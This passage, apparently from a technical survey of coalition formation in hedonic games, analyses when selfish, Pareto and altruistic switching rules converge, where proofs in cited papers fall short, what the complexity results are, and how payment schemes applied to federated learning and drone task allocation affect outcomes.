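L and X start together, as do F and Y. F gets 1 and would get 2 by joining L and X, so F moves. This lowers L's payoff from 3 to 2, and L can get 3 again by joining Y, who is now alone. F is left with X and follows L again.

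| Partition | Payoffs of F, L, X, Y | W | The only selfish switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L,X}, {F,Y} | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 8 | F joins L and X |
| {F,L,X}, {Y} | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 | L joins Y |
| {L,Y}, {F,X} | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 8 | F joins L and Y |
| {F,L,Y}, {X} | 2, 2, 0, 2 | 6 | L joins X |

The fourth switch restores the first partition, and X and Y never move. Each of the four partitions allows only one selfish switch, so changing the order of play or choosing destinations more carefully cannot break the cycle.

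The game has a Nash-stable partition, the grand coalition, where everyone gets 0 and would also get 0 alone. No selfish switch can lead there, because the last player to join would already be getting 0 alone and so would not strictly gain. Each of the ten remaining partitions also has at least one selfish switch. The selfish rule therefore never ends in this game unless it starts in the grand coalition.

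The cycle depends on F joining pairs that would be better off without it. If L and X could refuse F, the starting partition would be individually stable. (The Pareto and altruistic rules also stop there at once, with W at 8.)

### Banning past coalitions

Saad and colleagues try to prevent cycles with a history set, a list of past coalitions that each player keeps. A player treats any coalition on its list as worth 0, whatever its actual value. They claim that "inspecting the preference relations" shows that every switch leads to a partition that has not occurred before. If that were true, switching would have to end.

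The paper describes the list in two ways. In the step-by-step algorithm, a player that moves adds the coalition it leaves to the list. In the definition, the list contains every coalition the player "was a part of in the past", including those that changed because someone else joined or left. The four-player game gives a different result under each version.

If players store only the coalitions they leave themselves, the cycle continues. F's list comes to contain {F,Y} and {F,X}, while L's contains {F,L,X} and {F,L,Y}. F always moves into {F,L,X} or {F,L,Y}, which are not on its list because L was the one who left them. L always moves into {L,Y} or {L,X}, which are not on its list because they ended when F joined. All four switches therefore remain attractive each time the cycle repeats.

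If players store every past coalition, switching stops after three switches:

1. F joins L and X. L's list now contains {L,X}.
2. L joins Y for a payoff of 3, since {L,Y} is not on its list.
3. F joins L and Y. L's payoff falls to 2.

L would now like to return to X for a payoff of 3, but {L,X} is on L's list, so it counts as 0. No one else can gain, so the run ends at {F,L,Y}, {X}.

This version forces switching to end in the game of Saad and colleagues, where payoffs are never negative. A player moves only to a coalition it values above 0, which must be one it has never belonged to, and each player has only 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions to try. Saad and colleagues also claim that the final partition is Nash-stable, but this is true only if L's payoff in {L,X} is 0. With the actual payoffs, L still gains by moving. The history set also makes the run end with W at 6, below its starting value of 8.

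The four-player game fits the setting of Saad and colleagues if we add a third task, because they assume more tasks than agents. Let F and L be tasks and X and Y agents. The third task starts alone and has so much traffic that any coalition containing it is worth 0. It gains nothing by moving, and no one gains by joining it, so the cycle is unchanged. Saad and colleagues don't allow an agent to abandon tasks that no other agent is serving, but X and Y never move, so this restriction makes no difference. The payoffs don't come from their formula for throughput and delay, but their proof doesn't use that formula either. They also let players clear their lists from time to time to respond to changes such as new tasks. If players cleared their lists at {F,L,Y}, {X}, L would leave for X and the cycle would resume.

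*The Coalitional Switch off Game of Service Providers* adopts the history set and concludes that the resulting partition is "always Nash-stable", no matter how the members of a coalition divide its value. The two-player chase is a counterexample because it has no Nash-stable partition. A history set can make player 2 ignore the payoff of 3 it would get alone, but player 2 would still gain by leaving.

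A history set can still be useful for stopping a program, as long as the user rechecks the final partition with the original payoffs. If any player would still gain by moving, the run stopped because of the history set, not because players had no better option.

### A proof that assumes its conclusion

Chu and colleagues claim in a theorem that switching reaches a stable partition under the selfish and Pareto rules. Their proof starts by naming a first partition and a "terminal stable coalition partition after finite switch operation". They then suppose this last partition is not stable. Some device would then switch, so the partition would not be the last one, which is a contradiction.

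The contradiction shows only that if switching ends, it ends at a stable partition. This follows from the definition of stability, since a run stops only when no one wants to switch. The theorem also requires switching to end after finitely many steps, but the proof assumes this when it refers to the final partition.

The same argument would appear to prove that the four-player game reaches a stable partition from {L,X}, {F,Y}. If someone wanted to leave the last partition, it would not be the last, so no one wants to leave it. The argument would be valid if there were a last partition, but this run has none.

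The conclusion is correct for the Pareto rule if every switch requires a strict gain, although it needs a different proof. It remains unproved for the selfish rule. Devices in the system of Chu and colleagues may still stop switching in practice, because crowding makes popular servers less attractive. To prove this, the researchers would have to derive it from their payoff formula and rule out endless switching between tied coalitions, which their version of the rule allows.

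### Deciding in advance whether a run will end

Zech and Bullinger say that switching possibly converges from a starting partition in a given game if at least one sequence of switches reaches a stable partition, and necessarily converges if every sequence does. In the game with A, B and C, selfish switching possibly converges from the singleton partition, since A can join C, but it doesn't necessarily converge, because of the loop between B and C. In the four-player game, no sequence of selfish switches from {L,X}, {F,Y} reaches a stable partition.

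For the selfish rule, Zech and Bullinger prove that deciding possible convergence is NP-hard and deciding necessary convergence is coNP-hard. A fast general method for either problem would also solve a large family of other problems for which no such method is known. The results hold for additively separable games, fractional games, and modified fractional games, in which the divisor counts a player's companions but not the player. They also cover individual stability.

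The proof encodes a problem known to be hard as a coalition game. The problem is to decide whether some sets in a collection of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Some players represent elements and others represent sets. A set's player can leave its initial coalition only after the players for its three elements are in the same coalition. If enough set players leave to form an exact cover, another player moves into the coalition they left, which lets one last player, γ, move.

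Zech and Bullinger then connect γ to a small game that is known to cycle. For possible convergence, the cycling stops only if γ (or several players like it) can join. For necessary convergence, the cycling starts only if γ becomes free. A method for telling whether the switching stops would therefore also solve the puzzle. The construction works with any suitable cycling game, so one small example is enough to show that the general question is hard.

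Small games can still be checked directly. With 10 players, a program can list all 115,975 partitions, record the selfish switches between them and look for loops. With 20 players there are about 52 trillion partitions, too many for this to be practical. For games of that size, it is better to look for a structure, such as symmetry, that guarantees the switching ends, or to run the procedure with a limit on the number of switches. Reaching the limit doesn't prove that the run would never end.

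A stable partition can exist even when switching cannot reach it from some starting points. Brandt and colleagues describe games where this happens with individually stable partitions, and under the selfish rule it happens with the grand coalition in the four-player game.

### Random games

Selfish switching can also go on forever in games that weren't designed to make it cycle. In *Stability in Random Hedonic Games*, Bullinger and Kraiczy (2024) study additively separable games in which each player's value for every other player is drawn independently and uniformly at random between −1 and 1. They prove that the probability that a Nash-stable partition exists tends to 0 as the number of players grows. In a large game of this kind, selfish switching will therefore almost certainly never end, whatever the starting partition.

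A count of the possible partitions shows why. Take a partition into k coalitions in which nobody is alone. For it to be Nash-stable, each player must like its own coalition at least as much as each of the others, and must not prefer to be alone. Bullinger and Kraiczy show that the probability of this for all n players at once is at most

((1 − 2⁻ᵏ)/k)ⁿ.

The denominator is k because a player's own coalition has to be its favourite of the k. The 2⁻ᵏ is the chance that the player's total value for each of them is negative, in which case it would rather be alone. There are at most kⁿ/k! partitions into k coalitions, so the expected number of Nash-stable ones is at most (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ/k!. When n is large, this bound is small for every k, because the numerator is tiny for small k and k! is enormous for large k. For 100 players, the bounds for all k add up to less than 0.001. Partitions in which somebody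 is alone need a separate argument.

The result is very different if coalitions can refuse new members. Bullinger and Kraiczy give a fast algorithm that finds an individually stable partition with a probability that tends to 1. It first forms small groups whose members all value one another at ½ or more. It then merges 20 such groups at a time and adds the leftover players. Players get enough value from their initial group to outweigh the strangers they meet in the merger, so everyone is better off than they would be alone.

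The mergers make the coalitions large enough that some member is likely to object to any outsider. Each member has roughly an even chance of objecting to a given outsider, so the chance that all m members accept is about 2⁻ᵐ. The final coalitions have a size proportional to the logarithm of n, which makes it unlikely that even one player could enter another coalition unopposed. Many players would still like to move, but someone in the coalition they want to join always objects. The algorithm builds this partition directly, so the result does not show that players who switch one at a time would reach it.

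If the two players in each pair had the same random value for each other, the game would be symmetric and selfish switching would always end. Drawing the two values independently creates many pairs in which one player wants to be in a coalition with the other, but the other doesn't want the same.

If values are uniform over a range with an average above 0, the probability that the grand coalition is Nash-stable tends to 1 as the number of players grows. With 1,000 players and values between −0.9 and 1.1, for example, a player's payoff in the grand coalition is about 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 18. A player would prefer to be alone only if its payoff were negative, which would put it more than five standard deviations below the average.

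## Running the Pareto rule: why it always ends and where it gets stuck

Letting a coalition refuse new members prevents some cycles but not all. Under the Pareto rule, the coalition that a player leaves can also block the move, and switching then ends in every finite hedonic game.

A run of the Pareto rule always ends because there are finitely many partitions and none can occur twice. Suppose one did. At least one player moved in between, and each of its moves raised its payoff. Other players' moves can't have lowered that payoff, because the player had to agree to anyone joining or leaving its coalition, and switches between other coalitions don't affect it. The player must therefore be better off the second time, which is impossible because the partition is the same.

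This argument needs only the players' rankings. When payoffs are numbers that we can add up, total welfare is a potential function, and Zech and Bullinger use this to prove the result. The run always stops at a contractually individually stable partition, whatever the order of play, so every hedonic game has one.

A minimum coalition size can break the guarantee, as *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose four players must form coalitions of two or three, so they can only split into two pairs. One popular player and each of the others value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. Either member of the pair without the popular player gains by joining the other pair, and nobody objects, although the move leaves the former partner alone, below the minimum size. No permitted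 partition is therefore stable. The guarantee returns if the rule also forbids switches that leave a coalition below the minimum.

### How much the start matters

In the next game, the Pareto rule ends before anyone moves. P values Q at 3 and R at −1, Q values R at 3 and P at −1, and R values P at 3 and Q at −1.

| Partition | Payoffs of P, Q, R | W | Stable under the Pareto rule? | Pareto-optimal? |
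|---|---|---|---|---|
| {P}, {Q}, {R} | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| {P,Q}, {R} | 3, −1, 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| {Q,R}, {P} | 0, 3, −1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| {P,R}, {Q} | −1, 0, 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| {P,Q,R} | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

When everyone is alone, P would like to join Q, but Q would lose 1. When P and Q are together, Q would like to leave, but P would lose 3. R would like to join them, which would raise Q's payoff from −1 to 2 but lower P's from 3 to 2. When all three are together, nobody wants to leave.

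A single player's veto can block large gains. In the earlier game, B stops A from leaving B to join C, which keeps W at 2 instead of 6.

A run from the singleton partition can't leave anyone worse off than alone, because everyone starts with the payoff of being alone and nobody's payoff ever falls. The same holds for any other individually rational starting partition. If the starting partition isn't individually rational, a player can end up worse off than alone. For example, if Q starts with P, Q's payoff stays at −1.

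A player who starts in a coalition worse than being alone can sometimes escape, but Zech and Bullinger prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a run from a given start can reach an individually rational partition. This holds even if every value is 1 or −1. In their proof, a player x dislikes everyone in its coalition and would rather be alone, but another member, y, likes x and vetoes its departure. Player y will leave only for a second coalition, and only after k other players have joined it. Each of these k players represents a point in a network, and players whose points are linked dislike each other and veto each other's entry. Player x can therefore leave only if the network has k points with no links between them, and deciding whether such a set exists is a well-known hard problem.

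Vetoes can keep a partition in place even when no player is content with it. Bullinger and Kraiczy use the term "exit denial" for partitions in which every player has a companion who would be worse off if that player left. No player can then leave with the consent of everyone left behind, even if the player would prefer to be elsewhere.

Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues rely on this in a fast algorithm that builds a contractually individually stable partition for any additively separable game. The algorithm picks unassigned players one at a time as decision makers. Each decision maker either starts a new coalition with all the unassigned players it likes, or joins an existing coalition and brings along those whom the decision makers there don't dislike. It chooses whichever pays more. The players it brings have no say, and they can't leave later because the decision maker would object.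 Some of them may have large negative payoffs. (An earlier algorithm of this kind could fail because players chose a coalition without counting the friends they could bring.)

Zech and Bullinger leave open whether there is a fast method for finding a partition that is also individually rational. Running the Pareto rule from the singleton partition always produces such a partition, but the run may be very long.

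### Stable under the Pareto rule but not Pareto-optimal

When P, Q and R are all alone, the Pareto rule allows no switch, even though the grand coalition would give each of them 2 instead of 0. Two players have to move to get there, and the first move always hurts someone. If P joins Q, for instance, Q is worse off until R arrives. The Pareto rule tests each switch separately, so it blocks P's move. If P and R could join Q together, all three would agree.

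Finding a Pareto-optimal partition therefore requires a method that can compare whole partitions.

One such method is serial dictatorship, in which players take turns choosing their favourite coalition from the players who remain. *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010) shows that it is fast and always gives a Pareto-optimal partition in additively separable games if no value is 0. Each chooser takes every remaining player it likes, even if they dislike it. If P chooses first in the game above, it takes Q, who ends up with −1.

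### The Preference Refinement Algorithm

Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein (2013), in *Pareto Optimality in Coalition Formation*, propose a method that guarantees individual rationality too. Their Preference Refinement Algorithm uses perfect partitions, in which every player is in one of its favourite coalitions. Many games have no perfect partition, so the algorithm first ignores some of the players' preferences and then restores as many as it can:

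1. For each player, treat all coalitions at least as good as being alone as tied for first place. The singleton partition is now perfect.
2. Pick a player and restore part of its ranking, so that only its better coalitions are tied for first place.
3. Look for a perfect partition under the new rankings. If there is one, keep the change. If not, undo it and don't ask for that much for this player again.
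4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to try, and return a perfect partition for the final rankings.

In the game with P, Q and R, each player at first requires a payoff of at least 0. Suppose the algorithm raises P's requirement to 2, which the grand coalition meets. The algorithm then tries 3, but P gets 3 only in a pair with Q, who would rather be alone, so P's requirement stays at 2. The same happens for Q and for R, and the algorithm returns the grand coalition.

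The result is always Pareto-optimal. If another partition made one player better off and nobody worse off, the algorithm could have set a higher requirement for that player and still found a perfect partition.

The algorithm can also improve an existing partition. For each player, step 1 then treats as tied all the coalitions that the player likes at least as much as its present one, and the final partition leaves nobody worse off. A user can run the Pareto rule first and apply the algorithm to the partition where the rule gets stuck.

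The algorithm needs few requests per player even when rankings are long, because it can halve the remaining range each time. A player who ranks 512 coalitions needs about nine requests. The difficulty is in step 3, because finding a perfect partition can itself be NP-hard. The table shows which problems have fast methods. "Hard" means NP-hard for finding a partition and coNP-complete for checking one. The last row comes from Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, and the others from Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein.

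| Type of game | Finding a Pareto-optimal partition | Checking whether a given partition is Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| General, with ties | Hard | Hard |
| General, without ties | Fast | Hard |
| Roommates (pairs or alone) | Fast | Fast |
| Players judge a coalition by its worst member | Fast | Fast |
| Anonymous | Hard | Hard |
| Additively separable, no value of 0 | Fast | Hard |

Checking whether a partition is Pareto-optimal can be harder than finding a Pareto-optimal one, because any convenient partition will do when finding one, while checking requires ruling out every possible improvement on the given partition. For additively separable games in general, finding a partition that is both Pareto-optimal and individually rational is NP-hard. Testing whether a partition is stable under the Pareto rule is easier, since it only requires checking each single switch.

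All these methods also depend on honest rankings. Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein cite a theorem that no procedure can always return an individually rational, Pareto-optimal partition and also make honest reporting every player's best strategy. The theorem applies even to marriage games with at least four players who can declare some partners unacceptable.

### Weaker forms of consent

A rule can also require the consent of only some of the players involved. *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe, 2022) shows that switching can cycle with three players if only the coalition joined has to agree. Changing every −1 to 0 in the game with P, Q and R gives a version of the paper's example. P joins Q, Q leaves to join R, R leaves to join P, and P leaves to join Q again. This can happen because no player minds a newcomer or can stop a companion from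 leaving. The players could avoid the cycle if R joined P and Q while they were together, since nobody would want to leave the grand coalition.

Switching with this kind of consent always ends in additively separable games if the players use at most one nonnegative value x, for example if every value is 1, −2 or −5. Everyone in the coalition joined must value the mover at x, and each player left behind loses at most x, so W can fall only when a player moves to a smaller coalition. For each switch, take the size of the new coalition minus the size of the old one, counting the mover in both. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe prove that, with n players, these differences add up to at least −n(n − 1)/2 over any run, however long. In an endless run, the movers' own gains would therefore increase W without limit, which is impossible.

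If a player needs consent only from the coalition they are leaving, some games have no stable partition. One such game has a host and three guests. Each guest values the host at 1, and the host values each guest at −4. Guest 1 values guest 2 at 0, guest 2 values guest 3 at 0, and guest 3 values guest 1 at 0. All other values are −4. Suppose guest 1 is with the host, who would like to leave but can't because guest 1 objects. Guest 3 joins them and gets 1. This lowers guest 1's payoff to −3, so guest 1 leaves, and the others don't object. Guest 2 then drives out guest 3 in the same way, and guest 1 drives out guest 2, so guest 1 is again with the host.

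*Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe, 2023) uses copies of this game to prove that deciding whether a stable partition exists under this rule is NP-complete. But switching always ends if the players use at most one value that is zero or negative.

Majority votes are another compromise. In a joint vote, the members of both coalitions vote together, and a switch goes ahead if the mover gains and at least as many of the others gain as lose. In additively separable games with only two different values, this process always ends. If only one of the two coalitions votes, a stable partition may not exist even with two values. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe give four-player games with values of 1 and −4 that have none.

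Zech and Bullinger consider a family of voting rules in which a player can switch coalitions only with a certain share of the votes in the old coalition and a certain share in the new one. Indifferent members don't count. Unless both shares are 100%, some additively separable game cycles forever. For example, if leaving requires unanimity and joining requires 90%, their construction gives a game with 23 players. At each switch, nine members of the new coalition gain and one loses. The outvoted member then moves to the other coalition, where again nine gain and one loses, and so on.

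| Whose consent the mover needs | Always ends? | Additively separable games in which it always ends |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in both coalitions (the Pareto rule) | Yes | All |
| Everyone in the coalition joined | No | At most one value that is zero or positive |
| Everyone in the coalition left | No | At most one value that is zero or negative |
| A joint majority of both coalitions | No | At most two different values |

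In symmetric additively separable games, all these rules end because even the selfish rule does. Gairing and Savani, in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (2015), prove that they end quickly if both coalitions vote, with one requiring at least half the votes and the other more than half.

### When a veto is justified

A veto makes sense when members have a right to what they would lose. Aziz, Brandt and Harrenstein mention students who already have a dormitory room or a roommate and will take part in a reallocation only if they do at least as well as before. Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe mention international alliances such as NATO and the European Union, which require unanimity to admit a member, but they consider unanimity impractical and perhaps undesirable for smaller groups.

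Vetoes over joining and leaving need separate justifications. Housemates may have a right to refuse a new tenant but not to stop an old one from moving out. But if business partners have taken out a loan together, those who stay have good reason to object when one leaves. Where no such obligation exists, a veto over leaving can trap a player in a coalition that is worse than being alone, as P traps Q.

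The Pareto rule also protects any advantages players start with, whether or not they have a right to them. P can keep its payoff of 3 only because the run began with Q in its coalition. If nobody has a prior claim, the singleton partition is a fairer start, although in that game it leaves everyone with a payoff of 0.

In the federated learning system of Chu and colleagues, a device seems to have no right to a fixed share of a server's bandwidth. A veto lets one device block a switch that would slow it down slightly and help many others a great deal. If the players can transfer payoffs, they can get around such a veto by paying for consent. In the game with A, B and C, A and C could give B the 1 it would lose and still gain 4 between them.

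## Running the altruistic rule: total welfare as the quantity that rises

The altruistic rule allows a switch if A and C together gain more than B loses, even if B does not consent and receives no compensation. Every switch therefore raises total welfare, so the run always ends.

### Why switching ends

Suppose player i leaves coalition S for coalition T, and let R be the summed payoffs of everyone in the other coalitions. Total welfare is W(S) + W(T) + R before the switch and W(S−i) + W(T+i) + R after it. R cancels, so

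change in W = [W(T+i) + W(S−i)] − [W(T) + W(S)].

The altruistic rule allows the switch only if this difference is positive. W therefore rises with every switch, so no partition can recur, and the run must end because there are finitely many partitions. This holds for any starting partition and any order of play, whether or not the game is additively separable.

W is also an exact potential, which is a stronger property than rising with each move. Hasan (2026) explains in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* that a game has an exact potential if each move changes the mover's utility and the potential by the same amount. W meets this definition when utility is the mover's marginal contribution, but not when it is the mover's own payoff. When B joins A and C, its marginal contribution rises from 0 to 2, matching the rise of 2 in W, while its own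 payoff falls by 1.

Chu et al. and Lu et al. both prove their results with W as the potential, but they define the mover's utility as the sum of the payoffs in its own coalition and in a second one, which it might join or has come from. A player with several possible destinations then has several utilities in the same partition, whereas the definition allows only one. Using marginal contribution as the utility repairs both proofs, because the change in W equals the mover's new marginal contribution minus its old one. Marginal contribution is also the score in Lu et al.'s marginal utility order.

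The rule requires the combined total of the two coalitions to rise, even if the total of one falls. *Coalition Formation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning Enabled Channel Estimation* (2025) gives the correct formula but explains it as requiring both coalitions to improve. When A leaves B for C, the old coalition's total falls from 2 to 0 and the new one's rises from 0 to 6. The combined total rises from 2 to 6, so the formula allows a switch that the explanation would forbid.

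Lu and colleagues' algorithm contains a restriction of this kind. Before a drone compares scores, it checks that joining the new team would raise that team's total and that leaving the old team would raise that team's total. In practice, drones leave only teams that have more capacity than their task needs and join only teams that have less. W still rises with every switch, so the run ends, but it can stop at a partition that the altruistic rule would improve.

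### Where it stops

A partition with the highest possible W is always stable under the altruistic rule, since no switch can raise W. *Coalition Formation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning Enabled Channel Estimation* states this as a theorem, and *Game-theoretic Distributed Learning Approach for Heterogeneous-cost Task Allocation with Budget Constraints* (2024) does the same for a similar rule it calls the "coalition expected order". However, a stable partition can have a much lower W than the best one.

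With one choice of numbers in Hasan's four-player example, players 1 and 2 value each other at 3, as do players 3 and 4, and all other values are −1. In the grand coalition, each player gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so W is 4. If one player leaves, W falls to 2, so the altruistic rule allows no switch. But if players 1 and 2 could leave together, the result would be two pairs with a W of 12. If the positive values are 2 instead of 3, the grand coalition is still stable with a W of 0, although the two pairs would have a W of 8.

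The starting partition determines the outcome here. From the singleton partition, the first switch must form one of the two good pairs and the second must form the other, so the run always reaches 12.

Switching never lowers W, so W is at least as high in the final partition as in the starting one. Hasan uses this for symmetric games, where selfish and altruistic switches are the same. An approximation algorithm first finds a partition with a fairly high W, and agents then switch from there until the partition is stable.

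The altruistic rule also allows switches from some partitions where the Pareto rule allows none. One example is the game with P, Q and R when everyone starts alone. P joins Q, which raises W from 0 to 2, and then R joins them, which raises it to 6. All three players end up with a payoff of 2, including Q, whose payoff was −1 before R joined.

### When other coalitions are affected

The proof requires R to stay the same, so a switch must not change payoffs in any third coalition. Every hedonic game meets this condition. Hasan warns that shared capacity or competition between coalitions would break it. If a switch raises the combined payoff of two coalitions by 2 but takes capacity worth 3 from a third, the altruistic rule allows the switch and W falls by 1.

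Chu and colleagues' rule for reallocating bandwidth meets the condition because only the two servers involved in a switch redivide their bandwidth. However, they state their algorithm for dividing bandwidth as an optimisation over all servers. Running it in that form after every switch would change payoffs in other coalitions, so the two-coalition test would no longer measure the change in W.

The proof has a gap even when bandwidth is reallocated only between two servers. W rises with each switch, but it now depends on the division of bandwidth as well as the partition. The same partition can recur with a different division, so having finitely many partitions no longer guarantees that the switching ends.

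A small example shows that such a run can go on forever. Three servers each have one device that never moves, whose payoff is the square root of the server's bandwidth. A fourth device gets 0 everywhere and doesn't directly affect the others' payoffs. When it switches, the server it leaves and the server it joins divide their combined bandwidth equally, which maximizes the total payoff of their two fixed devices.

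| Switch by the fourth device | Bandwidth of servers 1, 2, 3 | W |
|---|---|---|
| Start at server 2 | 8, 8, 16 | 9.657 |
| To server 3 | 8, 12, 12 | 9.757 |
| To server 1 | 10, 12, 10 | 9.789 |
| Back to server 2 | 11, 11, 10 | 9.796 |

The partition is now the same as at the start, but the bandwidth is more even. Servers 1 and 2 still have equal amounts and server 3 has a different amount, so the device can repeat the round of moves. Each round shrinks the difference to an eighth of its size but never to zero, and W rises every time.

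There are two ways to guarantee that the switching ends. One is to require each switch to raise W by at least some fixed amount. The available bandwidth limits W, so only finitely many such switches are possible. The other is to find the best division among all servers for each partition and compare W for the whole system before and after the switch. W then depends only on the partition again, but every test involves all the servers.

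Chu and colleagues' algorithm has a further step that their proof doesn't cover. After a switch, the two edge servers choose how many times to combine their devices' results before the next report to the central server, so as to maximise their own profit. Each extra round uses time for sending results and leaves less for training, so in their formulas the devices' payoffs fall as the number of rounds rises. A server could therefore wipe out the gain that justified the switch by increasing the number of rounds. The proof holds if these numbers stay fixed while the devices are switching.

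### What carries over from symmetric games

In an additively separable game, the altruistic rule is the selfish rule applied to the symmetrised values vᵢ(j) + vⱼ(i). Halving these values gives the averaged game, where selfish switching ended in the grand coalition. Halving doesn't change which switches a player gains from, so the altruistic switches in the original game are exactly the selfish switches in the averaged game.

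Both positive and negative results about selfish switching in symmetric games therefore carry over to the altruistic rule in all additively separable games. *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* proves that finding a Nash-stable partition in a symmetric game is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a large class of searches for a local optimum. A fast general method for finding partitions stable under the altruistic rule would also solve this problem quickly.

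Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) consider only symmetric games in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* because averaging leaves W unchanged. They note an exception for results about games with restricted values. For example, in an aversion-to-enemies game with n players, each player values friends at 1 and enemies at −n. If one player likes another who dislikes it, their values for each other average to (1 − n)/2, which is neither permitted value.

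Averaging hides how payoffs are distributed. Pagano and Schlenga study Nash welfare, the geometric mean of all players' payoffs, which is 0 if anyone gets 0. In their example, a values b at 4 and c values d at 4, but b and d value their partners at 0. When a is paired with b and c with d, the payoffs are 4, 0, 4 and 0, so Nash welfare is 0. With averaged values, everyone gets 2 and Nash welfare is 2. Total welfare W is 8 in both cases.

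The same problem arises for B in the grand coalition, where it gets 1 with averaged values but −1 with the original ones.

### Paying players to follow the rule

If players can transfer payoffs, A and C can compensate B for its loss. When B joins them, A gains 1, C gains 2 and B loses 1, so all three are better off if A gives B less than 1, C gives B less than 2, and the two payments total more than 1. For example, if A gives 0.5 and C gives 1.5, the payoffs are 3.5 for A, 1 for B and 3.5 for C. The payments must stop if B leaves, since otherwise B could take the money and go.

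Negotiating a payment for every switch would be slow. A more general scheme replaces each player's payoff with its marginal contribution to W, so a selfish player gains from a switch exactly when the switch raises W. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) describes this as a standard way to assign utilities in distributed systems. Researchers in multi-agent learning call it the "Wonderful Life Utility", according to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), which cites Wolpert and Tumer.

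The scheme is expensive. In the grand coalition, the marginal contributions are 8 − 0 = 8 for A, 8 − 6 = 2 for B and 8 − 2 = 6 for C. They add up to 16, but W is 8. The players already receive 4, −1 and 5 from the coalition, so a sponsor would have to add 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 8.

The cost is always twice W in an additively separable game. The total payoff of a coalition is the sum of vᵢ(j) + vⱼ(i) over all pairs of members. If i leaves, the coalition loses this amount for every pair that includes i, so i's marginal contribution is the sum over those pairs. Adding up all the marginal contributions counts each pair twice, once for i and once for j:

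Σ [W(S) − W(S−i)] = 2W(S), summed over every i in S.

The same factor of two appears in Hasan's budget condition. In Hasan's model, a coordinator pays the participants in federated learning, and each member of a pair receives the full value assigned to that pair. The payments stay within budget only if twice the sum of the pair values is no more than the coalition's total surplus.

A simple solution is to pay each player half its marginal contribution. The payments then add up to exactly W, and players make the same choices because halving every payment doesn't change which coalition pays more. In effect, the two players in each pair split their joint value equally. A and B already get 1 each from being together, and A and C get 3 each. C gains 2 from being with B, while B loses 2, so C pays B 2 and both end up with 0 from the pair. The final payoffs are 4, 1 and 3, as in the averaged game,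 and nobody wants to leave. Any stable partition is Nash-stable once the payments are included, so no player ends up worse off than alone.

Another way to pay out exactly W is to give each player what it added to the coalition's total when it joined. Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2010) study this scheme in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*. They call the resulting games "Labor Union games" because players who stay don't lose pay when newcomers arrive. If A joins first, C second and B third, A receives 0, C receives 6 and B receives 2.

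| What each player receives in the grand coalition | A | B | C | Total | Do selfish players follow the altruistic rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 4 | −1 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Its marginal contribution | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 | Yes |
| Half its marginal contribution | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Yes |
| What it added on arrival | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Not always |

Paying by order of arrival can fail because A receives nothing for what C and B later gain from being with A. If A and a fourth player were worth 1 together, A would leave to join that player, and W would fall by 7. Augustine and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a player adds less to a coalition as the coalition grows, a property called submodularity. A player's gain from switching then never exceeds the rise in W.

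### Budgets outside additively separable games

The amount needed to give each player their marginal contribution depends on how the players' efforts combine. Suppose three players produce 6 together but nothing in smaller groups. Output falls to 0 if any one of them leaves, so each has a marginal contribution of 6. Giving all three that amount takes 18, or three times W.

Under submodularity, the payments never exceed the coalition's total, and the coalition's owner may have something left over. Augustine and colleagues call games with this payment scheme "Fair Value games" and describe players as employees choosing between companies. Suppose company X earns 4 if it has at least one employee, and company Y earns 1 on the same condition. If two employees are at X, each has a marginal contribution of 0, since the other could do the job alone. Either would gain 1 by moving to Y, which would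 raise W from 4 to 5. The payments would then be 4 and 1, equal to what the companies earn.

The Shapley value, which Lu and colleagues use to divide a team's total among its drones, gives a different result. Its shares always add up to the coalition's total. With both workers at X, each receives 2. A worker who moved to Y would receive only 1, so both stay and W remains at 4. In additively separable games, however, a player's Shapley value is half its marginal contribution, so selfish players who receive it do follow the altruistic rule.

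Augustine and colleagues prove that selfish switching also ends if players receive their Shapley values. Each switch raises a weighted sum of the totals of all the groups within each coalition, but this sum can rise while W falls.

*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) describes the same trade-off for a wider class of games. Marginal contributions are much easier to compute than Shapley values, which require exponentially many marginal contributions, but their total is harder to keep within a budget.

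Real participants may also have costs that only they know. *Compensation Design* (2026) notes that models of this kind typically let a designer choose the players' utilities with no budget constraint or private costs. Even in the game with A, B and C, C can profit by lying if only C knows how much it values B. If C claims a value of 1 instead of 2, equal sharing within pairs lowers its payment to B from 2 to 1.5, and B still gains 0.5 by joining. If C claimed a value below 0, B would stay away. C would then get 3, no more than by being honest, and W would be 6 instead of 8.

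### Who can be expected to follow the rule

Without payments, the altruistic rule suits machines that belong to a single owner. The owner can program a drone to move wherever it adds most to the total, and the drone has no interests of its own that conflict with this. The marginal contributions are only numbers in a program, so nobody has to pay them and it doesn't matter that they add up to twice W. Whether a budget is needed depends on the distinction in the subtitle of *Distributed control and game design* (2019), "From strategic agents to programmable machines".

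Lu and colleagues say their drones' individual objectives align with the global objective. This is true if a drone's objective is its marginal utility score, but not necessarily if it is the drone's Shapley share.

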